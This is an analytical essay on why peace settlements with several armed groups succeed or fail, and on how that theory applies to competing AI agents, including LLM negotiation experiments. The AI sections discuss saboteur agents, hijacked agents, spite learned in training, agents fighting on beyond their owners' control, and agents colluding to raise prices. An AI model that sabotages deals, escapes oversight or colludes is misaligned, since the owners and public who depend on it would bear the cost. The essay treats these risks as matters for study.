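Nilsson uses the 1996 agreement as an example of a partial settlement that worked. The MNLF stayed at peace while the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) and Abu Sayyaf kept fighting. Ghais's *How to Ruin a Peace Process* (2017) treats the same agreement as a mistake.

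The MNLF and the MILF, its splinter group, both wanted independence for the Muslim south. A government commission held exploratory talks with both and recommended negotiating with both, but the government began with the MNLF alone. The MNLF accepted autonomy in a deal signed in 1996. The MILF rejected the deal, recommitted itself to independence and grew stronger while the government was busy with the MNLF. The MILF's own negotiations began almost immediately after the signing and took nearly two decades to produce a comprehensive agreement, in which it too accepted autonomy. Ghais concludes that dealing with one group at a time prolonged the war.

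Nilsson and Ghais are mostly describing different things. The MNLF's peace held, by Nilsson's count, while the war in the south continued. Their disagreement would be about what joint talks would have achieved. Ghais points out that the MILF moderated its demands once it was negotiating, so it might have done so in the 1990s if the government had invited it. But the MILF also lost its main camp in a major war in 2000, which may have changed its mind as much as the talks did. Joint talks could also have ended without an agreement, leaving both groups at war.

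*Consequences of Excluding Armed Groups from Peace Negotiations* (Ghais, 2019) compares the Philippines with Chad. According to War Prevention Initiative's summary, Chad's government negotiated with the Movement for Democracy and Justice and left out the National Resistance Alliance. The first group compromised, and the second resumed fighting. Chad is a better test than most cases because the two groups had the same grievances and the same goal, so a difference in aims can't easily explain why they behaved differently.

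Ghais's theory is that armed groups at the table negotiate for benefits for themselves, such as posts for their leaders, jobs for their fighters and amnesty for war crimes. Once they have these benefits, they moderate their public demands and have something to lose. Groups outside the talks can get the same benefits only by fighting. This is plausible, but in both countries the government chose its partner, and it may have chosen the group that was readier to settle. *Terminating Terrorism with Negotiations* compares attacks in the southern Philippines by groups inside and outside the talks, and also finds a clear difference in how often and how intensely they fought. That difference, too, may reflect which groups the government chose to negotiate with.

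Ghais (2016), in *Inclusivity and Peacemaking in Internal Armed Conflicts*, found that in one case, the later talks with the MILF, an extreme group was left out "without detriment to peace". That finding was tested in 2017, when militants loyal to Islamic State, including part of Abu Sayyaf, seized the city of Marawi and held it for five months. As Nilsson would have predicted, the MILF did not go back to war, but the people of Marawi did not have peace.

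### Four ways to settle with several groups

When all the groups negotiate together, everyone can see the whole bargain. The government can balance a ministry for one group against a regional command for another, and no group joins later needing a post that somebody already holds. But the settlement has to satisfy every group at once, and any of them can hold out for more. If a draft has an 80 per cent chance of satisfying each group, and the chances are independent, it has a 51 per cent chance of satisfying all of them when there are three groups and a 26 per cent chance when there are six.

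Settling with one group at a time avoids the wait, but it weakens the position of any group still fighting. Suppose a government with a strength of 60 fights two rebel groups, each with a strength of 20 and its own region. If the army divides its forces equally between them, each group has a 20 / (20 + 30) = 40 per cent chance of keeping its region. If one group makes peace, the other faces the whole army and its chance falls to 20 / (20 + 60) = 25 per cent.

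Leaving aside losses from fighting, the government could offer the first group terms worth 0.45, more than the 0.4 that group expects from fighting alongside the second. It could then offer the second group slightly more than 0.25. Together the groups would get about 0.7, instead of the 0.8 they would expect if both fought on. A group that expects the other to sign first would accept anything above 0.25, because that is better than being left to fight alone. Both groups would benefit from a promise not to negotiate separately, but each would have a reason to break it. Duursma and Fliervoet describe this temptation, noting that part of an opposition may get better terms alone than collectively.

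The first group to sign also takes a risk, because once the second group has settled or lost, the government can turn its whole army on the first. The first group's chance of winning a new war would also be 25 per cent, so the government may break a promise worth 0.45. Even a group that cares nothing for its allies could therefore reasonably refuse a generous separate offer, unless an outside power guarantees it or the group keeps its weapons, as commanders did in Driscoll's account of Tajikistan.

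A government that settles with groups separately might start with the strongest. This removes the most fighting capacity with one agreement, and the new partner may help against the rest, as the CNDD-FDD did in Burundi. But the strongest group will demand the most, and it may be given what the others were fighting for. Groups' relative strength can also change during the talks. The MILF grew stronger while the Philippine government negotiated with the MNLF, so starting with the MNLF could have come to seem the wrong choice.

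Fourth, the groups can negotiate as a bloc, as Guatemala's rebels did. This removes the advantage of signing last and protects weak groups from being left alone. But the members first have to agree on what they want, and the easiest way is to combine everyone's demands. The bloc may be easier to talk to than six separate groups, but the long list of demands may make it harder to satisfy than any one of them.

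Separate settlements are much more attractive when the groups' demands overlap little, and the degree of overlap probably matters more than any general rule. The Philippines also had a communist insurgency throughout these years, but nobody thought that autonomy for the Muslim south had to wait for a settlement with the communists, because they wanted something else. In Burundi every group wanted places in the same army and cabinet, so each new deal meant reopening the earlier ones.

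### Whom to invite

Cunningham argues that wars with many parties can be settled if the peace process is designed to deal with the particular barriers they present. He advises including every veto player and no one else, because an unnecessary participant only adds demands and another party that must agree. Burundi's 1998 talks included too many political parties and shut out the main rebel armies.

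The advice is hard to follow when nobody knows which groups could fight on alone, but a mediator can still compare the damage from leaving out a real veto player with the damage from inviting a group that isn't one. If the first is three times as great, the mediator should invite any group with more than a one-in-four chance of being a veto player. By that standard, talks should usually include a few groups that aren't veto players.

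This calculation leaves out the danger, seen in Burundi, that invitations encourage commanders to break away, which creates more veto players. Mediators could instead let other groups join an agreement later, perhaps with some posts reserved for them, but reserving posts also rewards groups for waiting.

Ghais uses a slightly different test. In a talk reported in the Conflict Resolution Institute's *Inclusivity and Peace Negotiations*, she said that armed groups need a place only if they have a considerable following or sympathy in the wider community. This usually picks out the same groups as Cunningham's test, since popular groups find it easier to recruit and hide. The tests differ on an unpopular group with diamonds or a foreign sponsor, which could keep a war going for years. Cunningham would invite it, and the history of such wars suggests he would be right.

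Ghais's research also gives reason to doubt the second half of Cunningham's advice. In Liberia, where civil society was strong and united for peace at the time, talks that included civil society organisations and all the major armed groups supported a durable settlement. Ghais found that civic groups tended to raise public interests and the sources of the conflict, while armed groups bargained for themselves. Civic groups can raise these issues without a veto, so Cunningham's advice might still hold if it applied only to parties whose signature the agreement requires.

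Even a mediator who knows who the veto players are may be unable to invite them. Lanz (2011), in *Who Gets a Seat at the Table?*, separates the practical question of whether a party's presence makes a lasting settlement more likely from whether it is consistent with the mediator's values. The hard cases are parties that a settlement needs but whose leaders face charges in an international court or appear on a terrorist list. A 2010 US Supreme Court decision also left some mediators unsure whether helping a listed group negotiate was a crime. Lanz observes that mediators mostly decide such cases one by one.

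### Myanmar: refusing separate talks

Eight armed groups signed Myanmar's Nationwide Ceasefire Agreement in October 2015 and two more joined in 2018, but several of the strongest stayed out. The government had refused to admit some groups, and others then declined to sign without them. Demanding that every group sign can therefore leave an agreement with fewer signatories than a more modest demand would. *Exclusionary Inclusion (2024)* argues that outside mediators, by promoting inclusion as a principle, unintentionally helped exclude certain armed groups and crowd out civil society.

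The army seized power in February 2021, destroying much of what remained of the ceasefire. Two signatories, the Karen National Union (KNU) and the Chin National Front (CNF), went back to war against the army. This partial settlement failed among its signatories because the strongest of them staged a coup, not because of violence from the groups outside.

The KNU and the CNF now belong to a coalition, SCEF, with two groups that never signed, the Kachin Independence Organization (KIO) and the Karenni National Progressive Party (KNPP). They formed it on 30 March 2026 with the shadow government that opposes the coup, and two resistance groups from central Myanmar have since joined. Burma News International's *Ethnic Armed Groups in Myanmar Reject Junta Peace Overtures, Vow Coalition Unity* reports that the coalition refuses any separate talks meant to divide it. The military sent representatives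 to Aizawl, India, to approach the CNF, which turned them down. The KIO says it would join a dialogue that included everyone.

The military has tried to negotiate on other terms. Its leader, Min Aung Hlaing, who has since become president, promoted a 100-day peace initiative that ran from 21 April to 31 July. It left out the main forces fighting his troops (Burma News International, *Analysts Doubt Progress of Myanmar Junta's '100-Day Peace Initiative'*, 2026). A deal with groups that are not fighting requires few concessions from the army and does little to end the war.

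Outside pressure for talks grew during the summer. In July the envoy of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) met the rival sides separately. Burma News International's *ASEAN Special Envoy Holds Engaging Talks with Myanmar's Resistance Government* describes this as the first time ASEAN had formally included the resistance in high-level talks. AsiaOne's *Myanmar civil war nears a rare opening for talks* (2026) reported in August that negotiations were becoming possible, partly because the military had regained ground.

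That opening has not changed the coalition's position. In October the CNF and the All Burma Students' Democratic Front, both signatories of the 2015 ceasefire, rejected an invitation to talks as a "ploy", according to DVB's *Myanmar regime invitation to 'peace talks' rejected by CNF and ABSDF* (2026). DVB's *KNU and KNPP reject separate peace talks* (2026) reports that in November the KNU and the KNPP insisted that any dialogue mediated by Thailand must be with SCEF.

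The example with two rebel groups helps explain the refusal. Each member would be in more danger if the army could settle with the others and concentrate on fighting that member alone, and the groups that signed in 2015 have already seen what happened to one agreement with this army. A military that is gaining ground can also offer more to a group that breaks away and is better able to punish the rest, so the coalition's promise is harder to keep than when the army was losing.

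The coalition is united, but its terms are still hard for the military to accept. It aims to remove the armed forces from politics permanently and to abolish the 2008 constitution, which protects their power. The KNPP rejects talks based on either that constitution or the 2015 ceasefire. These demands may be reasonable after a coup, but they offer the present military leadership little that it would prefer to fighting. SCEF also does not represent every veto player. Its listed members do not include the Arakan Army, which controls most of Rakhine State in the west, and two armed groups in the north-east made their own ceasefires with the military in 2025 after pressure from China, so even a full agreement between SCEF and the army would be a partial settlement.

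### Sudan: a dispute over who is a party

In October 2020, Sudan's transitional government signed a partial settlement, the Juba agreement, with several rebel groups, including two from Darfur. Two important groups stayed out, one led by Abdelaziz al-Hilu and the other by Abdel Wahid al-Nur. Neither brought the settlement down. In April 2023, war broke out between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group whose leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, had led the government's side in the Juba negotiations.

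The armed groups then took sides with little regard to who had signed. The two Darfur signatories eventually fought beside the army, and al-Hilu, who had refused to sign, joined an alliance with the RSF in February 2025. A complete list of rebel groups in 2020 would have left out the most dangerous veto player, because it was part of the government.

Attempts to end the new war ran into disputes about who should attend peace talks and in what capacity. When the United States convened talks in Switzerland in August 2024, the RSF sent a delegation but the army stayed away. The army wanted to be invited as the government of Sudan, since attending as one of two warring parties would put the RSF on an equal footing with it. It also objected to the presence of the United Arab Emirates, which it accuses of arming the RSF. The Emirates deny this.

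The same objection came up the following year. In September 2025 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the Emirates proposed a humanitarian truce followed by a transition to civilian rule. The RSF said in November that it accepted the truce. The army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, rejected the American mediators' plan and said the four-country group was biased as long as the Emirates belonged to it.

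If the army is right about the weapons, the Emirates may hold a veto of their own, which is a good reason to include them in the talks as a party but not as a mediator. The same would apply to Egypt, which favours the army. Excluding such states would make the talks look more neutral but would not remove their influence over the war.

The four countries' plan also excluded violent groups linked to the Muslim Brotherhood from any role in Sudan's future, although Islamist brigades were fighting on the army's side. Whether excluding them is safe depends on whether those brigades could keep fighting without the army, and no outsider can be sure of that. The RSF is a clearer case of the conflict Lanz describes. In January 2025 the United States concluded that RSF members had committed genocide, yet the group held so much of the country that no ceasefire could work without it.

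## Which conditions of a multiparty civil war AI agents would share

Researchers who study conflict between AI agents use the theory of war as failed bargaining. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites Fearon and Powell and lists private information and commitment problems among the reasons agents with different goals might fight. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on Fearon to ask the same question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. Their examples of war mostly involve countries, so extending the comparison to veto players and spoilers in civil wars is an inference, and there have been no wars between AI agents to test it on.

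### Whether AI agents could be veto players

A veto player needs aims of its own. A million copies of one model working for one owner towards one goal would be at most one veto player, but two copies working for rival owners would be separate parties. Hammond and colleagues point out that making each agent faithful to its user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. Counting owners with different aims therefore gives a better first estimate of the number of parties than counting agents.

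It is only a first guess, because a group of agents may develop aims that no owner gave it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compares such groups to corporations, which can pursue goals that differ from those of their members.

A veto player must also stay united, and a faction of AI agents would probably do this better than a rebel army. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can exchange information very fast and that one coordinator can deal with every agent directly, without layers of officers. They also expect copies of one model to disagree less. A copy with no self-interest would lack a rebel commander's reasons to leave the faction.

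An AI faction could still lose members or split in other ways. If an outsider hijacks one agent, the same trick will often work on its copies, so the faction could lose most of its members at once. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a blog post comparing worlds with one dominant AI and with many, suggests that agents that keep learning from one another may drift from their original values. Copies that learned from different experiences could then become separate parties.

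The ability to fight on alone is the hardest condition for AI agents to meet. An agent needs computing power, electricity, money and somebody's permission to run. If its owner can switch it off, the owner holds the veto, just as Rwanda might hold it instead of M23. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that even a self-improving AI would have to wait for chips and power, which people add over months and years. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep markets of AI agents separate from the open internet and have people check actions that affect the outside world. These measures would make it even harder for an agent to continue a conflict against everyone else's wishes.

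An agent with its own income, on servers that nobody else could shut down, might pass the test if it could survive an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one AGI or several will shape the future, give a simple condition for this. A second AGI survives if

lag behind the first + time to prepare a defence < time the first needs to prepare an attack.

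Suppose the second AGI is 15 days behind the first and needs 3 days to prepare a defence. It survives if the first AGI needs 30 days to prepare an attack. If the second is 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days to prepare, it never becomes a lasting party to the conflict. Close races between developers should therefore produce more veto players than races with a clear leader.

### Five firms and one radio band

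Suppose five firms run delivery robots in one city, and all the robots use the same radio band. Each firm has an AI agent that negotiates for airtime and controls the firm's transmitters. The airtime is worth 100 a day if the firms share it in an orderly way. Any agent can jam the band by transmitting at full power, and if one does, the others do the same. Each firm then gets airtime worth 14 a day.

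An equal split gives each firm 20, so all five prefer it to jamming. Because jamming affects everyone, all the agents also expect the same fight. As in the earlier example of dividing a prize, the settlement range may be small, but some division is always better than fighting.

Whether each firm has a veto depends on how long it can keep jamming. If a regulator can find and disconnect a transmitter within a day, a firm that jams loses its own airtime and the other four recover the next day, so it can spoil an agreement briefly but not block it. Without a regulator, agents with the same aims and abilities can jam for as long as their firms pay the electricity bill, so all five firms have a veto.

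Outside enforcement is probably the biggest difference between most AI agents and armed groups. Firms have the courts and police that Walter found missing in civil wars, and a state can fine them or cut off their electricity. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* observes that people who imagine many AIs trading peacefully usually assume that human law and property rights will still exist. That assumption is reasonable for agents that work for firms in one country, but less safe for agents that serve rival states or for agents that control so much infrastructure that a government hesitates to act against them.

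### How the settlement range could close

Clifton warns that training could make agents more willing to fight. If training rewards an agent for outscoring its opponents, the agent may learn to give up some of its own score to lower theirs. This kind of spite is more dangerous when there are more parties.

In the radio example, a firm that jams loses 6 and its four rivals lose a combined 24. An agent that values each unit its rivals lose at a quarter of a unit of its own would be indifferent between jamming and the equal split. With only two firms and the same proportional losses, each would lose 15, and an agent would have to value its rival's loss as much as its own gain to be indifferent. In general, the threshold with *n* equal parties is 1/(*n* − 1). An agent that cared only about the average rival's loss would have the same threshold however many rivals it had, so the exact reward used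 in training matters.

More precise weapons could also close the range. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues that an AGI could attack chosen systems with little collateral damage, and that the victim might not notice it for a long time. Suppose that an agent can secretly attack one rival's network, with an even chance of taking over that rival's airtime. If the other firms trace the attack, which happens with probability *q*, they expel the attacker and it gets nothing. Starting from an equal split, the attacker expects

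(1 − *q*) × (20 + 0.5 × 20) = 30 × (1 − *q*).

Attacking is better than keeping the peace whenever *q* is below one third. At *q* = 0.1, each firm expects 27 from its own attack, and no division of 100 gives all five firms 27. An unequal split would make attacking more tempting for the firms with less. The five attacks could not all succeed, but as in Ray's model, that does not remove the incentive to attack.

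Hammond and colleagues expect attacks to be hard to trace in large networks of agents, partly because an attacker can make someone else look responsible. They suggest permanent identifiers for agents and logs that reveal tampering. In this example, such measures would only have to catch more than a third of attackers.

### What agents could learn by inspecting each other

A firm whose robots rarely need radio would lose little from jamming, so it could reasonably demand more than 20. But any firm could claim this, and five parties have ten relative strengths to judge. AI agents might have an advantage here, because they may be able to prove things about themselves that an armed group can only assert.

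Clifton suggests that agents could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them report only what the agents need to reach a bargain. A rebel group would benefit greatly from something similar, such as a way to prove how many fighters it had without revealing where they were. Disclosure can also spread, because once the strongest parties can prove their strength, the others will take silence as a sign of weakness, which gives the next strongest a reason to reveal theirs.

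Inspection fails when the information it reveals would also expose a vulnerability. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that parties that receive private information normally can't credibly promise not to exploit it afterwards. Hammond and colleagues note that an AI system might be able to commit to erasing what it learned, which people can't reliably do. Inspection therefore works best for agents that can also make binding promises.

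Clifton also doubts that inspection will always be possible. The only way to learn how willing a very complex agent is to fight may be to run expensive simulations of it, and even then the agent may be hiding something. A simpler problem is that if a firm's directors can overrule its agent, reading the agent's code would not reveal whether the directors were bluffing. People would therefore still hold much of the private information, as they do in human disputes.

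### Binding promises

Agents that can read each other's programs can make promises that depend on those programs. Suppose two firms share a radio band, and each firm's agent submits a program that shares airtime if the other program is identical and jams otherwise. Because the programs are identical, both share. If one agent switched to a program that always jams, the other's program would jam too, leaving the first agent worse off. Game theorists call a pair of programs a program equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing its own program.

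Agents that can read each other's code can cooperate, but they won't necessarily do so. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium if each player submits a program that always takes its equilibrium action. If jamming was the best reply to jamming in the original game, two programs that always jam are still in equilibrium.

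Early versions of the idea also required programs to match exactly, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes as brittle. With five firms, a software update at any one of them could end the agreement. Later versions let programs prove things about each other or simulate each other, though simulation can leave everyone worse off by making new threats possible. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the top programs in an early tournament ignored their opponents' code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that the programs language models write for such games can analyse an opponent's strategy and adapt to it.

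Binding promises could weaken the incentive to hold out. An agent could commit never to give a late signer better terms than an early one, so nobody would gain by waiting. Faster negotiation would not have the same effect, because it would not reduce the reward for signing last.

But a rival could commit first to accepting no less than 26. The firms would then compete to commit first instead of to sign last, and two of them might make incompatible commitments before either learned of the other's. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a June 2026 post by DiGiovanni, describes how two agents might prepare for this. Each can make partial commitments early and leave the rest until it knows more, or even refuse to find out what the other has committed to, so that the other gains nothing by committing first.

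DiGiovanni's model has only two agents, and a clash probably becomes more likely as agents are added. Suppose each agent has a 10 per cent chance of committing to more than an equal share. Two agents would make compatible demands 81 per cent of the time, but five would only 59 per cent of the time. Clifton suggests that agents whose first commitments clash try a second bargaining procedure before fighting. This fallback seems more useful than stronger commitments alone, which could lock in the clash.

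Agents could also bind themselves to carry out threats. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was built to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders were incapacitated. They note that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene. Human control keeps an agent from fighting on alone, but it may therefore also make the agent's promises less reliable.

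### When one agent is about to become stronger

A commitment problem could arise even if the agents knew everything about each other. Suppose one firm will have jam-proof robots next month, which would raise the value it places on a fight from 14 to 50. The other four could then expect at most 50 between them, compared with 56 from fighting now, so they have a reason to fight now if that would stop the upgrade.

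This again meets Powell's condition, because the shift in power is 36 and peace saves only 30. AI agents might face such shifts often, because a new model or a large purchase of computing power could quickly change their relative strength. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* presents extremely fast shifts as less of a concern. It estimates that training a successor takes three to six months, which leaves time for only a few rounds of improvement in a close race.

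Clifton points out that the stronger party could solve the problem by committing either to compensate the others or not to become much stronger. A state could make that promise credible for the firms by enforcing their contracts. Armed groups rarely have anyone to enforce their agreements, except perhaps a foreign guarantor.

### Merging into one successor

Agents could go further and build a new system to act for all of them, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". This resembles forming a single national army after a civil war, but the new system could in principle follow the agreement without relying on the former rivals' goodwill.

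Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied what such a system should do if its founders disagree about the facts as well as about what they want. An obvious approach is to give each founder's interests a fixed weight. Critch shows that this can waste opportunities to make every founder better off by its own estimate. A system that wastes none must judge each founder's interests using that founder's own beliefs, and must give more weight over time to founders whose beliefs predict events well:

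new weight of founder *j* ∝ old weight × probability that *j* gave to what the system observed.

Suppose the five firms start with equal weights of 20 per cent. One gives an event a 90 per cent chance, and the other four give it a 30 per cent chance. If the event happens, the first firm's weight rises to 43 per cent. If the firms make the same forecasts about a second event and it also happens, that weight rises to 69 per cent. Every firm can accept the arrangement at the start because each expects its own forecasts to be the most accurate, just as both sides of a bet expect to win.

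The losers of the bet will be less happy afterward, so the agreement lasts only if they can't leave. Critch also assumes that the founders already know one another's beliefs, which removes much of the private information problem. His results extend to any number of founders, but the starting weights always add up to 1, so five firms agreeing on them would face much the same difficulty as in dividing the airtime. Critch warns that if the bargaining is too complicated, parties may give up and build separate, competing systems.

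Timing is another obstacle. Clifton thinks AI agents might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design a trustworthy successor, and that stopping to build one could leave an agent dangerously far behind. A merger might also leave some parties out. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes a scenario in which the two strongest AIs, one American and one Chinese, form a coalition and divide the world between them. This partial settlement would leave every weaker party facing a stronger opponent than before.

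### Copies, allies and spoilers

Firms can easily copy software, so any rule that gives each agent a share gives firms a reason to create more agents. If registered agents share the band's airtime equally, a firm that registers a second one raises its share from 20 to 33 per cent. If all five firms do so, each is back to 20 per cent, but the talks have ten participants. Burundi's mediators created a similar incentive when they negotiated with breakaway commanders. The problem is easier to fix with firms, because a regulator can give shares to owners and require each agent to identify its owner. It would be much harder to fix if agents could earn money and act without an owner.

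Alliances between AI agents might change faster than those between armed groups. Mampilly argued against Christia that ordinary fighters often refuse to follow a leader who changes sides. Software has no such loyalty unless somebody builds it in, so an agent could join a new coalition within seconds without losing any strength.

Agents that can bind themselves could also form more stable alliances than rebel leaders can, and they might do so with similar models. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems built from the same base model may reason about one another more easily, and *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* predicts that strategies with similar rules for cooperating will recognise each other. Three similar agents could form a bloc and divide most of the airtime among themselves. Stable cooperation can also be bad for people, since agents that can agree about airtime may also be able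 to agree to raise delivery prices.

Spoiling is the mechanism most likely to be stronger among AI agents. In Kydd and Walter's model, an attack damages trust more when people think the other side could have prevented it. People will probably expect a firm to control its software much better than a rebel leader controls his fighters. Suppose the other firms think a firm is 70 per cent likely to be sincere, and expect an attack from its systems in 5 per cent of months if it is sincere and 50 per cent if it is not. One attack would lower their estimate that it is sincere to 19 per cent, compared with 47 per cent in the earlier example of a government and moderate rebels. If an outsider had hijacked the firm's agent, the other firms would be reasoning sensibly from misleading evidence.

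AI agents might also retaliate before anyone had time to investigate. Hammond and colleagues describe the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated traders contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, though they did not start it. The exchange temporarily halted trading, and a similar safeguard for AI agents could be a rule that they wait an hour before retaliating. This would give investigators some time, provided that waiting did not leave the victim defenceless.

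### One system or many

Some researchers expect conflict to become more likely as the number of independent AI systems grows. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) compares a world of several AGIs to a security dilemma with many players, in which one aggressive party can draw the others into a conflict they did not want. If each of 50 systems independently had a 2 per cent chance of being aggressive, the chance that at least one was aggressive would be 64 per cent.

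That figure overstates the danger if one aggressor cannot do much damage. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that well-behaved AIs could contain a rogue one, as societies contain criminals, if defence is at least as easy as attack. Research on veto players gives a similar reason not to count every aggressive system as a potential cause of war, since many could not keep fighting alone.

There may also be no aggressor to contain. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes disasters that no single person or machine causes. In its account, they come from processes, such as wars and economies, that would continue even if different agents took over the roles. This description fits competition between firms better than it fits Cunningham's theory, in which it matters a great deal which parties have a veto.

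Others expect capable agents to settle their differences however many agents are involved. According to a comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, having different values does not by itself lead to war, because the parties usually lose less by compromising. Fearon starts from the same point, which is a good reply to anyone who infers war from disagreement alone, but he goes on to explain why rational parties fight anyway. Hammond and colleagues argue that bargaining often fails because of the parties' incentives, which greater ability does not necessarily change. More capable agents might be better at both proving their strength and hiding it.

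Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think many AGIs would be safer for humanity than one. If each AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant AGI gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. With many AGIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might also gain influence through coalitions, as small states do. *AI centralization and the One Ring* adds that people of roughly equal power restrain one another's worst aims because they depend on each other. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that the prospect of one project taking over could provoke its rivals to attack first.

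*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) considers the objection that having many systems "multiplies the points of failure". It replies that even a single powerful system would have to deal with people, institutions and other algorithms, so designers cannot avoid the problem of interaction by building only one. This is a persuasive argument for designing AI systems to cooperate, but it does not show that many powerful systems would be safer than one, because with many systems the number of parties able to prolong a conflict could still be much larger.

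Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between AGIs, and that their conclusion depends on such conflicts being rare. The civil-war evidence is a reason for caution about that assumption if several AGIs could each keep fighting alone and no state could restrain them. Their argument also depends on the AGIs differing from one another. If a hundred AGIs were copies of two models, and each model had a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, the chance that none of the hundred shared them would be 81 per cent. Using fewer models might help the agents agree, but it would also make them more likely to agree on something bad for people.

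## What experiments with negotiating AI agents show

Researchers have put groups of AI agents into games where several of them must agree, sometimes with one agent secretly trying to prevent agreement. The agents are language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and each is given written instructions on whom to represent and what goals to pursue. Agreement tends to be rarer in larger groups, but few of the games isolate the reason, and most give the agents no option comparable to continuing a war.

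### The 2023 negotiation games

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapted a role-play exercise used to teach negotiation. A company wants to build a coastal sports complex. It negotiates with the ministry that would help fund it, a workers' union, the regional governor, neighbouring cities and an environmental group. They have to settle five issues, such as the size of the grant and the protection of wildlife. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

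Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total, out of a possible 100, that it will accept. The agents talk for 24 rounds, and then the company proposes a final deal. The deal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five of the six parties, including the company and the ministry. Those two each have a veto, while the deal can leave out any one of the other four.

The researchers ran most versions about 20 times with GPT-4 playing every part. They told some agents to be greedy, maximising their own score while still seeking a deal. In other versions, one agent was a saboteur that would score more from no deal than from any deal.

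| Version of the game | Successful final deals |
|---|---|
| All six parties told to compromise | 81% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project greedy | 65% |
| Environmental group greedy | 57% |
| Company greedy | 27% |
| Saboteur chooses its own target | 63% |
| Saboteur told which party to target | 58% |

The greedy company did by far the most damage, but it had a veto and also wrote the final proposal, so we can't tell which power mattered. Testing a greedy ministry would have helped separate the two, because the ministry had only the veto. The fall from 81 to 63 per cent with a saboteur could be due to chance, since with 20 games per version the margin of error on the difference is about 27 points either way.

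The saboteur also changed the voting rule in practice. The rule normally allows one dissenter, but no deal could satisfy the saboteur, so a successful deal had to satisfy all five other parties, which gave each of them a veto.

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, repeated the basic game ten times with each of several later models. GPT-4o Mini succeeded in 80 per cent of games and Llama 3.3 70B in 70 per cent. They also had GPT-4o Mini play the company alone, with no discussion, and it did just as well. The description of the game was enough for it to guess what the others wanted.

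The program accepts a deal for each of the other parties whenever it meets that party's minimum, without a vote. This means no agent can hold out for more, and a saboteur can do harm only by misleading the company. The game mostly tests whether one agent can find a compromise.

### Adding parties

Abdelnabi and colleagues also removed some of the parties and measured how often the final deal satisfied all the rest. With GPT-4, the rate fell from 90 per cent with three parties to 81 with four, 66 with five and 33 with six. This fits the theory that extra veto players make peace harder, since a deal counted as a success only if it satisfied every party, as if each had a veto.

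But each added party ruled out some of the deals. The researchers counted 55 of the 720 deals that met the ordinary rule (García and colleagues corrected this to 77) and only 12 that satisfied all six parties. When the researchers kept all six parties and raised their minimums until only 17 deals met the rule, success fell from 81 to 30 per cent. The last party added was the environmental group, whose aims usually conflict with the company's, so the sharp drop from five parties to six could also be due to the distance between the parties' aims.

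Larger groups of AI agents can find it harder to agree, even when their preferences don't conflict. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on the same whole number between 0 and 50. No agent preferred one number over another. In 600 games with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, groups of four succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3 per cent. Most of the groups that failed ran out of time.

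If sixteen agents agree less often than four even when every number is acceptable to all of them, then confusion may also explain some of the decline in agreement in the other experiments, where agents bargain. Armies have this problem too, but it isn't the one Cunningham describes, and better software might remove it in AI agents.

The cleanest comparison of group sizes comes from a game without bargaining. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) had agents choose between attacking and doing nothing in each period. The game ended at the first attack or after ten periods. An agent did best by attacking while the others did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while another attacked. Mutual peace was better than mutual attack. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games with two agents and 20 with three.

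War broke out in 65 per cent of the two-agent games and 81.3 per cent of the three-agent games. Some increase is likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because there is one more agent that might attack. But Chupilkin's counts imply that the share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49 per cent (79 of 160) to 62 per cent (149 of 240). Sonnet never went to war in its two-agent games but did in six of its 20 three-agent games. Agents seem to have treated being attacked first as a greater risk when a third agent was present.

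That is decent evidence that adding a party can change how AI agents behave, though the pooled difference is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. The game is weak evidence about settlements, because the agents had no deal to sign. They also could not attack one rival and spare the other, or join a war between two others. In some of Gallop's examples, the ability to join such a war kept the peace. When Chupilkin let two agents exchange messages, wars fell to 42.5 per cent of games, but he did not test messaging with three agents.

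### Giving every party a veto

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) kept the number of parties at three and changed the voting rule. One GPT-4.1 agent made the final offer, and all three agents voted on it. Each had its own group's payoffs from the offer and from no deal. The agents played 12 games in which the parties' interests conflicted, twice each under each rule. Every game included one plan that would leave all three groups better off.

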